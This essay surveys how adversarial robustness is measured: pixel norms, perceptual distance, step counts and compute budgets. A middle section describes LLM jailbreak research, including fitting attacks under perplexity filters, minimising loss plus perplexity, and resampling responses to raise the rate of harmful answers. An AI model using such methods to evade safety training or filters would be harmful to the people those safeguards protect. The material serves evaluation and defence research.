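How much this matters depends on ε. A limit of 0.3 is about 77/255, almost ten times the usual limit for small photographs, and MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a few strokes separate one class from another. For photographs, Jacobsen and colleagues give one example: removing a tennis ball produced an L2 distance of 23.2, compared with 24.3 for an almost invisible perturbation. The original photograph also contained a strawberry, so its true label was already ambiguous. None of these studies found a photograph that changed class under an L∞ limit of 8/255, and the labelling argument looks fairly safe at that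 size. It is much less safe for L0, which lets the attacker change the chosen pixels by any amount.

### Replacing the pixel norm with perceptual distance

One response to these problems is to keep the limit but use a better measure of difference. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares a neural network's internal activity as it processes each of the two images.

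An image classifier works in layers, and each layer produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each one. These numbers, called activations, respond to features such as edges and textures. To compute LPIPS, a program runs an image through the network and rescales the list at each position to have length 1, so that only its pattern matters. It then divides each layer's numbers by the square root of the number of positions in that layer, which stops large grids from dominating. Finally, it joins all the numbers into one long list, φ(x). The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their lists:

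d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original version of LPIPS also weights the features using human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out, so they did not have to collect such judgements. The developers of LPIPS had found that it matched human vision well even without the weights.

They tested the measure on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then a second image, and said whether the two were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, which came from seven attacks at three strengths each. When the two images were identical, people called them different 4.1% of the time.

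For the L∞ attack, people called 7% of pairs different at a limit of 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. This partly supports the pixel norm, since a small enough limit keeps changes nearly invisible at a quick glance. But people can often see changes at 8/255, at least on these photographs. The task was harder than the one Sen and colleagues set, because participants saw each image only once and briefly.

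LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. LPIPS followed human judgements better than L2 did, even with an untrained network. However, the correlation compares averages for each attack, so it shows that LPIPS is good at ranking kinds of attack by visibility, but not that it can be used to judge whether a particular image looks altered.

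Limiting the size of a change may not always control how visible it is. Laidlaw and colleagues ran two attacks under the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, and people called 9% of image pairs different for the first attack and 27% for the second. The second attack may have used more of the permitted distance, or it may have found changes that people notice but LPIPS scores as small.

Sen and colleagues had already found that another distance based on a network's activity fitted human judgements poorly. They compared the activations in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, an image classifier, at the point where participants first noticed a change to the macaw. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the PGD pattern. This gap is expected, because the last hidden layer feeds directly into the model's output, and PGD had been run against that same network to change its output.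 LPIPS draws on every layer, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that it matched human judgements best when computed with AlexNet, so the two studies don't conflict. They suggest that the activations of a network under attack are a poor measure of how visible the attack is to people.

Training with the perceptual limit had a clear benefit. Laidlaw and colleagues tested models on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks: L∞, L2, changes to JPEG compression, spatial distortion and recolouring. A photograph counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all five. A model trained under an L∞ limit was correct on 0.5% of photographs, one trained under an L2 limit on 12.3%, and one trained under an LPIPS limit on 32.5%, although its training had included none of the five attacks. The LPIPS-trained model was less accurate on unaltered photographs than an ordinary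 model, at 72.6% compared with 89.1%.

LPIPS is also less convenient than a pixel norm. Anyone can still check a finished image, but they need to know which network to use, since AlexNet gives distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does. There is no simple formula for bringing an image back within the limit, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to use an approximation. Like a step count, an LPIPS distance depends on a particular trained network, though that network need not be the one under attack.

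### Whether attackers need an unnoticeable change

Gilmer and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of how visible a change is would be of little use for security if attackers don't care whether people notice it. They examined the scenarios that papers had offered as motivation and found that an easier attack was usually available.

A driver could subtly alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but the error might only lead a person to review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would make it unreadable to the reviewer too. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it. At a checkpoint with a human guard, a good disguise works better than a pattern that fools only the face recognition system. In most of these cases, the attacker can also choose the starting input, whereas in the standard research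 problem they must start from a random image and can change it only slightly.

An attacker can even succeed by submitting unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. The perturbation is zero, so the attack passes any norm limit. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. The model trained with LPIPS misclassifies about 27% of ordinary photographs, compared with 11% for the undefended model.

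They also tried two obvious alterations on a defence for MNIST by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, the digit stayed readable but the model's accuracy fell to zero. In the other test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, and the model made a mistake after a median of 6 tries. If all digits were equally easy to attack, about one random line in nine would work. A slip of the pen could produce a similar mark, so this failure is fairly realistic, in that it is likely to occur in ordinary use. A norm limit would exclude the image, but a count of *random* tries would correctly show that the failure is common.

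The best answer to this objection is that norm limits were never meant to describe real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, explain that in their 2014 paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm-limited examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow adds in a note that research on small perturbations can still be useful basic science if it reveals how neural networks fail.

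By 2018 that hope had not been fulfilled. The most successful defences trained directly against the norm limit, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack. Laidlaw and colleagues' results two years later fit this pattern. Their model trained under an L∞ limit correctly classified 55.7% of photographs under an L∞ attack but only 4.6% under spatial distortion. The toy-problem argument is still a good reason to use norm limits for comparing models and attacks, since a benchmark needs clear rules more than realistic ones, but it is no reason to call an image realistic because it stays within the limit.

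## The case for separate limits on naturalness and computation

Perturbation size and step count are each used to answer several questions with one number. A third approach is to score how natural an input is, record how much computation it took to find, and use neither figure as a proxy for the other.

The effort needed to find an adversarial image is not a reliable measure of how natural it is. The one-step attack on GoogLeNet takes almost no computation, so a limit on effort alone would accept its images even though no camera would produce them. The same limit could reject the ImageNet-A photographs, which are entirely natural but took a lot of work to find.

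The most developed proposal of this kind is about language models. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko and colleagues (2024) compared jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers that its developer trained it to refuse. In their threat model, the attacker has a computing budget, and the company that runs the chatbot filters out text that isn't fluent enough.

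### A cap on perplexity

The filter uses perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is under a language model. The language model here is a very simple one. An N-gram model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the N − 1 tokens before it, using counts from a large collection of text. Boreiko and colleagues used N = 2, called a bigram model, which looks only at pairs of neighbouring tokens:

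P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

If "the" occurs a million times in the collection and "cat" follows it 500 times, the probability of "cat" after "the" is 1 in 2,000. A pair that never occurs must still get a small probability, because a single pair with zero probability would make the perplexity infinite.

For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the perplexity is

PPL = ( ∏ᵢ₌₂ⁿ 1 / P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁) )^(1/(n−1))

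Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities. Suppose a text has four tokens, and its three pairs of adjacent tokens have probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The inverses multiply to a million, so the perplexity is the cube root of a million, which is 100. If the last pair had a probability of one in a billion instead, the perplexity would be 10,000.

Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs in about a trillion tokens of text and set a loose cap of 38,276, which nearly all ordinary prompts pass. A model that guessed blindly among 32,000 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text, which is below the cap, and the text with the one-in-a-billion pair would pass easily. A loose cap suits a company that doesn't want to turn away customers with ordinary requests, but it is much better at excluding gibberish than at showing that a prompt is natural.

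### Why they counted word pairs

Boreiko and colleagues note that many jailbreaking methods already keep perplexity low and that perplexity filters are an established defence, so attacks face a fluency limit in practice even when researchers don't state one. They object to the usual practice of computing perplexity with a large language model. They say that such scores are not comparable across models and that people cannot interpret them. They therefore use a table of word pairs, even though a large language model predicts text far better.

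Perplexities from different large models aren't directly comparable, because each model has its own training data and often its own way of splitting text into tokens. The same prompt might have a perplexity of 200 under one model and 900 under another. If researchers score each prompt with the model under attack, a fixed cap of 500 would allow the prompt against the first model and forbid it against the second. The second model could then look safer only because it assigns higher perplexities. The bigram table avoids this problem because it gives a prompt the same score whichever model is under attack.

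The bigram table also lets researchers see why a prompt scored as it did. A large model gives a probability for each token too, but nobody can trace that probability back to a count in a particular set of texts. Boreiko and colleagues could look up the word pairs that successful attacks relied on. Many were rare, some never occurred in the collection, and others came mostly from particular kinds of text, such as Reddit posts or computer code.

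The disadvantage of a bigram model is that it scores only two tokens at a time. In "the end of the day after the first of the", every pair of neighbouring words is common, so the perplexity is low, but a person would notice at once that the phrase means nothing.

### Measuring computation separately

Boreiko and colleagues measured each attack's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Their formal definition sets a fixed limit only on perplexity. They report the computation next to each attack's success rate and leave the limit on computation open. This seems sensible, since a reader worried about a student with a laptop needs a different limit from one worried about a government.

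Each attack was adapted to the cap before the comparison, so that it searched for prompts the filter would accept. This affects the ranking. Some attacks use discrete optimisation, changing a prompt one token at a time and keeping the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. Without a cap, these searches often produce gibberish. Other attacks use a second language model to write fluent prompts. After adaptation, the attacks based on discrete optimisation did clearly better, although one would expect a fluency cap to favour those that use a language model. Success rates against recent safety-trained models were also lower than earlier papers had reported.

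This result is a problem for the step-count criterion. A long mechanical search can find prompts that work while staying within a limit on naturalness, so a prompt that took many steps to find does not necessarily fail the fluency test. The limit is loose, however, and a prompt that passes may still look strange to a person, which weakens the point somewhat.

### Whether a cap on steps describes an attacker

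Two groups of researchers who specialise in breaking defences have argued that a cap on steps is not a fair description of how much computation a real attacker can do. This question is separate from whether steps measure naturalness.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say it is not meaningful to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially, for example, to fewer than several thousand iterations. In their view, if two models are equally robust but an adversarial example takes one second to make for one and ten seconds for the other, the extra time does not make the second model more robust.

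Carlini and colleagues add that few reasonable threat models include an attacker who can compute 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. They recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as needed to develop the best attack. To check whether an evaluation has run long enough, they suggest doubling the number of iterations and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often, which would mean it had not finished.

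A cap on steps also excludes the wrong attackers. Carlini and colleagues say that, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 on ordinary photographs, attacks with full access to the model generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations. Attacks that can only send inputs and see the outputs often need orders of magnitude more, and over 100,000 queries is not unusual. An outsider attacking a commercial system usually has only this kind of access. A cap of 1,000 steps would therefore accept examples made by someone with a complete copy of the model and reject those made by a more typical attacker.

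Claims that an attack would take too much computation have also proved unreliable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined a defence that randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had tested it against attacks that considered a few fixed resizings, the strongest of which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a stronger attack that covered many more resizings as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged the gradient over random resizings at each step, much as Athalye did for the rotated guacamole cat. This reduced accuracy to zero without changing any pixel by more than about 8/255, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

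Some limit on the attacker is still necessary. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with no limits could alter the model's weights, or change a picture so much that it showed something else, and no defence against adversarial examples could stop this. They discuss limits on what the attacker may change and what access the attacker has. One is a limit on the number of queries, which resembles a step cap but has a practical basis. A company can count the requests from an account and close the account, but it has no way to count the gradients that a person computes on their own copy of a model.

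The best argument for considering computation is that the amount an attack requires does deter some attackers. Carlini and colleagues say that attackers exist where they have something to gain, and doubt that many people have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars. They also accept that, if an attack is very unlikely and mistakes do little harm, a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs may not be worth having. By the same reasoning, an attacker who stands to gain little will give up if the attack takes enough computation.

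Computation time matters more when the attacker needs more adversarial examples. Someone who needs one picture won't care whether it takes one second or ten. A spammer who needs a million different pictures would wait about 12 days at one second each and 116 days at ten, or would have to rent ten times as many computers to finish in 12. The extra time or expense is a real deterrent to the campaign as a whole, but it doesn't make any single picture less realistic.

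The amount of computation an attack uses matters even less when the aim is to find a model's worst-case behaviour. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but a deliberate search may find the failure. If a powerful attacker searches hard and finds no failure, that is strong evidence that ordinary bad luck won't cause one either. That evidence is weaker if the attacker has to stop after 100 steps.

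### Steps are only part of the cost

Step count is a poor measure of an attacker's computation, partly because some steps take much more computation than others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network. They had to add up ten gradients at each step to get a useful direction, so each step took about ten times as much computation as an ordinary one. The defence's designers had tested it with a single step and a single gradient. With ten gradients per step, accuracy fell to 9% at an L∞ limit of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031.

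For language models, the differences can be larger. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, counted FLOPs with two standard approximations:

- running a model forwards, to get its output, costs 2 × N × T
- running it backwards, to get a gradient, costs another 4 × N × T

N is the number of parameters in the model (the numbers set during training), and T is the number of tokens in the prompt and response together. With 8 billion parameters and 200 tokens, a forward pass takes 3.2 trillion FLOPs and a backward pass takes 6.4 trillion, so a step that only computes one gradient takes 9.6 trillion. A step that also tests 500 possible changes to the prompt takes about 1,610 trillion, or 168 times as many, though each counts as one step.

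Beyer and colleagues chose FLOPs because a FLOP count doesn't depend on the hardware and depends less than running time on how well the program is written. They also consider it a reasonable proxy for the price of running a hosted model.

The other omission is sampling. A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Most evaluations optimise a prompt, ask for one response, and record whether it is harmful. An attacker can simply ask again. If a prompt produces a harmful response with probability p, the chance of getting at least one in n tries is

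1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p of a harmful response is 2%, a single response will probably be harmless, but 50 responses will include at least one harmful one about 64% of the time. This is also a problem for the step count κ, because κ then depends on how many responses the researcher collects after each step.

Beyer and colleagues treated the attack as a choice about how to divide one budget, B, between optimising and sampling. In simplified form, the constraint is

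C_opt · T + C_sample · n ≤ B

Here T is the number of optimisation steps (not tokens, as above), n is the number of responses sampled, and the two C terms are the compute used by one step and one response. Suppose a step uses 500 units of compute, a response uses 1, and the budget is 50,000. The attacker could take 100 steps and sample no responses, or take 10 steps and sample 45,000 responses. Both plans use the whole budget, but a cap on T alone would treat the second as using a tenth as much compute as the first.

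To see which divisions worked best, they ran existing attacks unchanged, saved the prompt after every step, and later collected up to 50 responses to each prompt, or 500 in some cases. They used the first 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and a separate language model scored how harmful each response was. The attacks worked in quite different ways, and the gains from adding sampling varied a lot. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

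| How the attack searches | Reduction in computation | Rise in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A second language model rewrites the prompt | 2.7 times | 16 percentage points |
| A genetic algorithm evolves readable prompts | 8.9 times | 21 percentage points |
| Gradients guide changes to individual tokens | 137.5 times | 37 percentage points |

The gradient-guided attack probably gained the most because each of its steps uses so much compute. In the example above, one step that tries 500 changes uses about as much compute as generating 500 responses. Prompts from early in the search already produced harmful responses some of the time, so much of the later optimisation was a compute-heavy way to make those responses more frequent. Beyer and colleagues also found that most ways of optimising had little effect on how harmful the responses were.

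The best division of compute between optimisation and sampling depends on the model. A vulnerable model may give harmful responses after very little optimisation, whereas a more robust one needs a lot before sampling is worthwhile. There is therefore no fixed rate for converting optimisation steps into total compute.

### Effort in hours

Neither step counts nor FLOPs include the work of the person who designs the attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has instead reported effort as the number of hours experts take to find a way past a model's safeguards. This includes time spent on reading, failed ideas and debugging, as well as the computer's search time.

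Human work can easily be the larger part of the total effort in an attack. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security, according to Carlini and colleagues. Only four of the defences they studied came with complete source code. Whether the code was public must have affected the total effort far more than whether an attack ran for 100 or 1,000 iterations.

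Hours of expert work describe an attacker's effort better than optimisation steps do, but they are hard to reproduce. They depend on the testers and their tools, and they fall sharply once somebody publishes a method. For example, averaging gradients over random changes took expertise to invent, but now anyone can copy it. Hours therefore describe how much work it takes to find an attack for the first time, and they are not directly related to how natural the resulting input looks.

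### Naturalness scores that a search can fool

The main weakness of the two-part approach is the naturalness score, which comes from a model. An attack can search for that model's mistakes just as it searches for the classifier's. Perceptual distance has the same weakness because it also relies on a neural network.

An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter will usually include the score in the search, for example by minimising

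(loss for the wanted answer) + λ · (perplexity)

where λ sets how much fluency matters. The search then favours inputs to which the scoring model gives a low perplexity, whether or not they are fluent. Carlini and colleagues insist that evaluators assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, so it is no use hoping that attackers won't know about the filter.

Suppose the scoring model wrongly accepts one string of gibberish in 10,000. This hardly matters for text that people type. But an attack that tries 500 changes per step for 250 steps tests 125,000 strings. Even if these were random gibberish, about 12 would pass by mistake, and a search that rewards a low score will find more. The attack can therefore produce a sentence of seemingly random words to which the scoring model assigns a fairly high probability and which the classifier gets wrong. Small scoring models and badly chosen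 thresholds make this more likely.

Naturalness and computation are not fully independent. Low perplexity is good evidence that a prompt is fluent if it came from an ordinary user, but much weaker evidence if the prompt was the best of 125,000 candidates. This is a good reason to report the size of the search alongside the naturalness score, but not to use it as the score.

PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, used a model that estimates how probable an image is. Before classification, it replaced each input with a more probable image close by, on the theory that adversarial examples lie mainly in improbable regions. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy under attack at an L∞ limit of 0.031, but they set aside attacks on the complete system, partly because of the computation required. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the complete system and reduced accuracy to 9%, so making images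 more probable under the model had not made them safe.

A similar result holds for Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a trained image generator can produce. Some images that the generator could produce were very close to real digits but were still misclassified. A naturalness test that checked only whether the generator could produce an image would accept all of them. The attack on the actual defence succeeded only 45% of the time, because the search for the closest image is imperfect and often changes the adversarial image.

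These image results have two possible explanations. The scoring model may have accepted images that people would find odd, or the images may have looked natural and still fooled the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did not ask people to judge the images because they were testing defences. Telling these explanations apart requires a judgement that played no part in the search, ideally from people, or at least from a scoring model that the attack had no access to.

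## Does the step count measure distance from the original?

With step size α, PGD can change a pixel value by at most kα in k steps, so a low step count limits the change. For the count to measure distance, a higher count would also have to mean a larger change. In a model simple enough to work out by hand, the count depends on the step size as much as on the distance. Real networks complicate this further because their gradients change direction during the attack.

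### A linear example

For example, a classifier might label colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels as "cat" or "dog". Each pixel has three colour values, so each photograph has 3,072 inputs, all between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A total above zero means "cat" and a total below zero means "dog". The weights have an average magnitude of 0.01, and one photograph of a cat has a total, or margin, of 0.5.

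If an attacker moves every input by c in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × c, or 30.72c. It reaches zero when

c = 0.5 / 30.72 ≈ 0.0163, or 4.15/255

The decision boundary is therefore 4.15/255 away under the L∞ norm. No smaller change can reach it, because the change that covers this distance moves every input in the direction that lowers the total.

The gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere, so PGD moves each input the same way at every step. If we ignore inputs that are already fully black or white, the step count is 4.15/255 divided by α, rounded up to a whole number.

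| Step size α | Steps needed | Change in the finished image |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1 | 8/255 |
| 2/255 | 3 | 6/255 |
| 1/255 | 5 | 5/255 |
| 0.25/255 | 17 | 4.25/255 |

As the count rises from 1 to 17, the change to the image shrinks by almost half, because smaller steps overshoot the boundary by less. A rule that accepted only images made in fewer than 10 steps would accept the three larger changes and reject the smallest.

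Even with a fixed step size, the count is a coarse measure of distance. A second cat photograph with a margin of 0.7 is 5.81/255 from the boundary, 40% further than the first. With an α of 2/255, the attack takes three steps to cross the boundary from either photograph.

The norm limit causes a different problem. With an ε of 8/255 and an α of 2/255, the linear attack reaches the limit in four steps. Projection undoes every later step, so if the attack hasn't succeeded by the fourth step, it never will.

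Attacks on real networks do succeed at the fifth step or later, but when they start from the original image, this can only happen because the gradient has changed direction and some inputs have reversed direction too. The later steps change the perturbation without moving any input past the limit.

### When one step is enough

The example might look too simple to matter, but some much larger models behave in nearly the same way. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks of the form

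f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x)

Each of the m neurons takes a weighted sum of the inputs, applies a fixed function ψ to it and multiplies the result by aᵢ, which is +1 or −1. All the weights are random, and the sign of the network's output f(x) determines the predicted class. The input vector x has length √d, where d is the number of inputs.

The proof shows that, with high probability, the output f(x) is no larger than about 1, the gradient has a length of about 1, and the gradient hardly changes unless the input moves a distance comparable to √d. The network is therefore almost linear over shorter distances, and a step of length about 1 is enough to change the sign of the output. For an input with 3,072 dimensions, the input's length √d is about 55, so the step is about 2% of that length, up to a constant factor.

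The theorem uses a single step size large enough to move nearly every input across the boundary in one step. Those inputs all have a step count of 1, whether they start near the boundary or further away, so the count doesn't distinguish between them.

These networks are untrained, and the proof doesn't cover networks whose number of neurons grows exponentially with d. Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarial training can make a network fairly resistant to one-step attacks, although multi-step attacks may still fool it. For such networks the step count does vary, but partly because of how the gradient changes during the attack.

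### Routes that double back

If an attack moves a pixel value up in five steps and down in two, the value ends only 3α from where it began. Another value might move up in all seven steps and end 7α away, even though the step count is the same.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, worked out how such reversals affect the size of a change for the Frank-Wolfe attack, a relative of PGD. Under an L∞ limit, each step of this attack uses the gradient to pick a target image in which every input has moved up or down by the full ε, and then goes part of the way there. The final perturbation δ is a weighted average of the moves to these targets, with an L2 length of

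‖δ‖₂ = ε√d · √(1 − 2 Σ cᵢcⱼ(1 − cos βᵢⱼ))

The sum covers every pair of steps i and j, and cᵢ is the weight of step i. The term cos βᵢⱼ is 1 if the two steps push every input the same way and 0 if they disagree on half of the inputs. Suppose an attack takes two steps with equal weights. The perturbation has the greatest possible length, ε√d, if no input changes direction, and about 71% of that length if half of the inputs do.

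Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran the attack on CIFAR-10 for 20 steps with a limit of 8/255, which allows an L2 length of up to about 1.74. The changes came close to this maximum against adversarially trained networks and were shorter against ordinary ones. Every run lasted the full 20 steps, even if fewer would have fooled the model, so the result shows only that the same number of steps can cover different distances. They add that this link between length and robustness disappears for PGD, because a large enough step size produces changes of nearly the maximum length against any network.

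### The objection to counting steps

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, made the most direct case against using the step count as a distance. They were responding to *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, which gives more training weight to photographs that PGD can turn into adversarial examples in few steps. They objected that the count takes only a few values and depends on the path the attack takes.

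The step count depends on the route the attack takes. In one experiment, PGD ran on a single image for up to 50 steps. The loss had almost stopped rising by the 14th step, and the model still gave the right answer at the end, so the image received the maximum count of 50. Another version of PGD chose a suitable step size each time and used momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction. It fooled the model on the same image after 14 or 15 steps (the paper gives both figures). The image had looked very safe only because ordinary PGD got stuck.

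This example mostly shows that one attack was stronger than the other. Ordinary PGD never succeeded, so its step count is undefined and 50 is only where it stopped. But someone who treated the recorded 50 as a distance would still have concluded that the image was far from a boundary that the second attack reached easily.

On CIFAR-10, with a maximum of 10 steps, Wang and colleagues found that the images with a count of 10 included some vulnerable ones among the safe ones. They also compared the counts with a measure of their own, the probabilistic margin:

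PM = (probability of the correct label) − (highest probability of any other label)

If a model gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for guacamole, the margin is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The margin is zero at the decision boundary and negative if the model is wrong. Images with step counts of 7 and 9 had almost the same typical margin, and images with the same step count often had very different margins.

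The probabilistic margin varies continuously, but it isn't a distance either. In the linear example, suppose the total of 0.5 is the gap between the raw scores for cat and dog. The usual conversion into probabilities gives 62% for cat and 38% for dog, a margin of about 0.24. If we double the weights and the constant, the total becomes 1.0 and the margin rises to about 0.46, although the boundary hasn't moved. PGD would still take the same number of steps, so in this respect the step count is the better measure. A disagreement between the two therefore doesn't show which one is wrong.

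Wang and colleagues computed the margin either on the original photograph or on the version PGD had altered. They preferred the altered version, which gave slightly better results. The margin on that version depends on where PGD ended up, not on when the model first went wrong, so a stronger attack could still change it.

### Training with the count

If the step count measured distance from the boundary well, a model trained with it should also resist attacks that weren't used to count the steps. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the table uses a loss that compares the correct label with its closest rival, and AutoAttack combines several strong attacks. All the attacks had the same norm limit.

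| Training method | Correct under PGD (100 steps) | Correct under Carlini–Wagner | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.9% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
| Weighted by step count | 54.8% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| Weighted by probabilistic margin | 55.3% | 48.9% | 44.2% |

Weighting by step count raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points under PGD, the attack that had supplied the counts, and lowered it by about 12 under each of the other two attacks. Weighting by the probabilistic margin avoided most of that loss, but accuracy under AutoAttack was still slightly lower than with no weighting. The margin improved accuracy under AutoAttack, from 48.1% to 50.6%, only when it was added to TRADES, a training method that explicitly balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness.

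Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*. Weighting by step count raised accuracy under PGD from 51.2% to 56.3% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 48.6% to 32.6%. They also ranked the 50,000 training photographs by how vulnerable each was to PGD and to Carlini–Wagner. The 10,000 most vulnerable photographs differed between the two attacks, so the order in which a step count ranks images may change with the attack.

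Gao and colleagues concluded that an image can be safe against one attack and vulnerable to another, so weights based on one attack misdirect training. This seems right, but a mismatch between attacks can't fully explain the results, because accuracy under Carlini–Wagner also fell when they used that same attack during training. About four-fifths of the photographs received weights below 0.2, and a model that mostly ignores that much of its training data might do badly even if the distances behind the weights were accurate.

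The clearest evidence about distance comes from Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They attacked a model trained with step-count weights, and their only change to PGD was to multiply the model's raw scores by 10 before computing the loss. The highest score stays the highest, so the model's answers don't change and every photograph remains exactly as far from the decision boundary as before. Yet accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 53.8% to 43.9%.

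Multiplying the scores changes how strongly the attack pushes the image towards each wrong label, because the gradient of cross-entropy weights each wrong label by its probability. Suppose the raw scores are 1.0 for cat (the correct label), 0.8 for dog and 0.5 for guacamole. Dog then receives about 57% of the push and guacamole 43%. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises dog's share to about 95%, so the attack concentrates on the label that is easiest to reach.

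Nearly a tenth of the test photographs, and possibly more, therefore survived 20 steps of one attack but not 20 of the other, although their distance from the boundary had not changed. More steps did not make up for the difference, as 200 very small steps of ordinary PGD hardly lowered the model's accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which training leaves a model's mistakes in place but makes its gradients less useful for finding them. On models from standard and friendly adversarial training, multiplying the scores made the attack weaker, so no single version of PGD gives the lowest count for every model.

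### How much each step moves the image

Attacks also differ in how far each step moves the image, so their step counts are hard to compare. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) measured this difference for targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. They made 1,000 adversarial examples with each of four loss functions and recorded how many iterations each example took to change the model's prediction to the target.

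In the first experiment, every attack multiplied its gradient, or the gradient's sign, by the same constant. The second experiment adjusted this multiplier at each step so that all the attacks added the same total amount of change. These are the average counts:

| What each step follows | Same multiplier | Same amount of change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of that gradient | 80 | 116 |
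| Raw score of the target label | 134 | 80 |
| Target's raw score compared with its closest rival | 126 | 95 |

Following the sign of the gradient took the fewest steps in the first experiment and the most in the second. It needed few steps in the first because taking the sign replaces many small gradient values with +1 or −1, so each step moved the image much further. PGD under an L∞ limit normally uses the sign too, so its step counts also depend on this choice.

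In the second experiment, Ozbulak and colleagues also compared step counts with the total size of the change. The loss that compares the target with its rival took 95 steps on average, 15 more than the loss based on the target's score alone, but produced a smaller total change. They concluded that more iterations do not necessarily produce a larger perturbation. More steps can produce a smaller change even when every step is the same size, because steps in different directions partly cancel out.

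The ranking didn't reverse for every loss. In the second experiment, cross-entropy took the fewest steps and also produced the smallest change by the L2 norm. An attack that takes fewer steps than another can therefore also make a smaller change, but we can't tell whether it did without measuring the change.

### Steps that shrink the change

In a minimum-norm attack, the usual relation between steps and distance reverses once the model gives a wrong answer. The attack returns the smallest successful change it has found so far, so extra steps can make that change smaller but not larger.

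*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduces a simple attack of this kind. At each step, the attack adjusts the direction of the perturbation and then sets its L2 length. If the current image fools the model, the attack multiplies the length by 1 − γ, where γ is a small number. Otherwise, it multiplies the length by 1 + γ. With a γ of 0.05, 20 successful steps in a row would reduce a length of 1 to about 0.36.

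This attack produced changes about as small as those from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, with about a hundredth of the iterations. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the untargeted version took under 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours for the earlier attack. Changes of about the same size could therefore have step counts that differ by a factor of 100, if we count every iteration of both attacks.

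A more recent attack shows the shrinking within a single run. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, looked for adversarial examples that alter as few input values as possible, which means minimising the L0 norm. A gradient can't minimise a count directly, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

Here δᵢ is the change to one input value. A change of 0.3 adds about 0.99 to the sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only about 0.09. After each step, the attack also cancels any change smaller than a threshold. It raises the threshold when the model is wrong and lowers it when the model is right.

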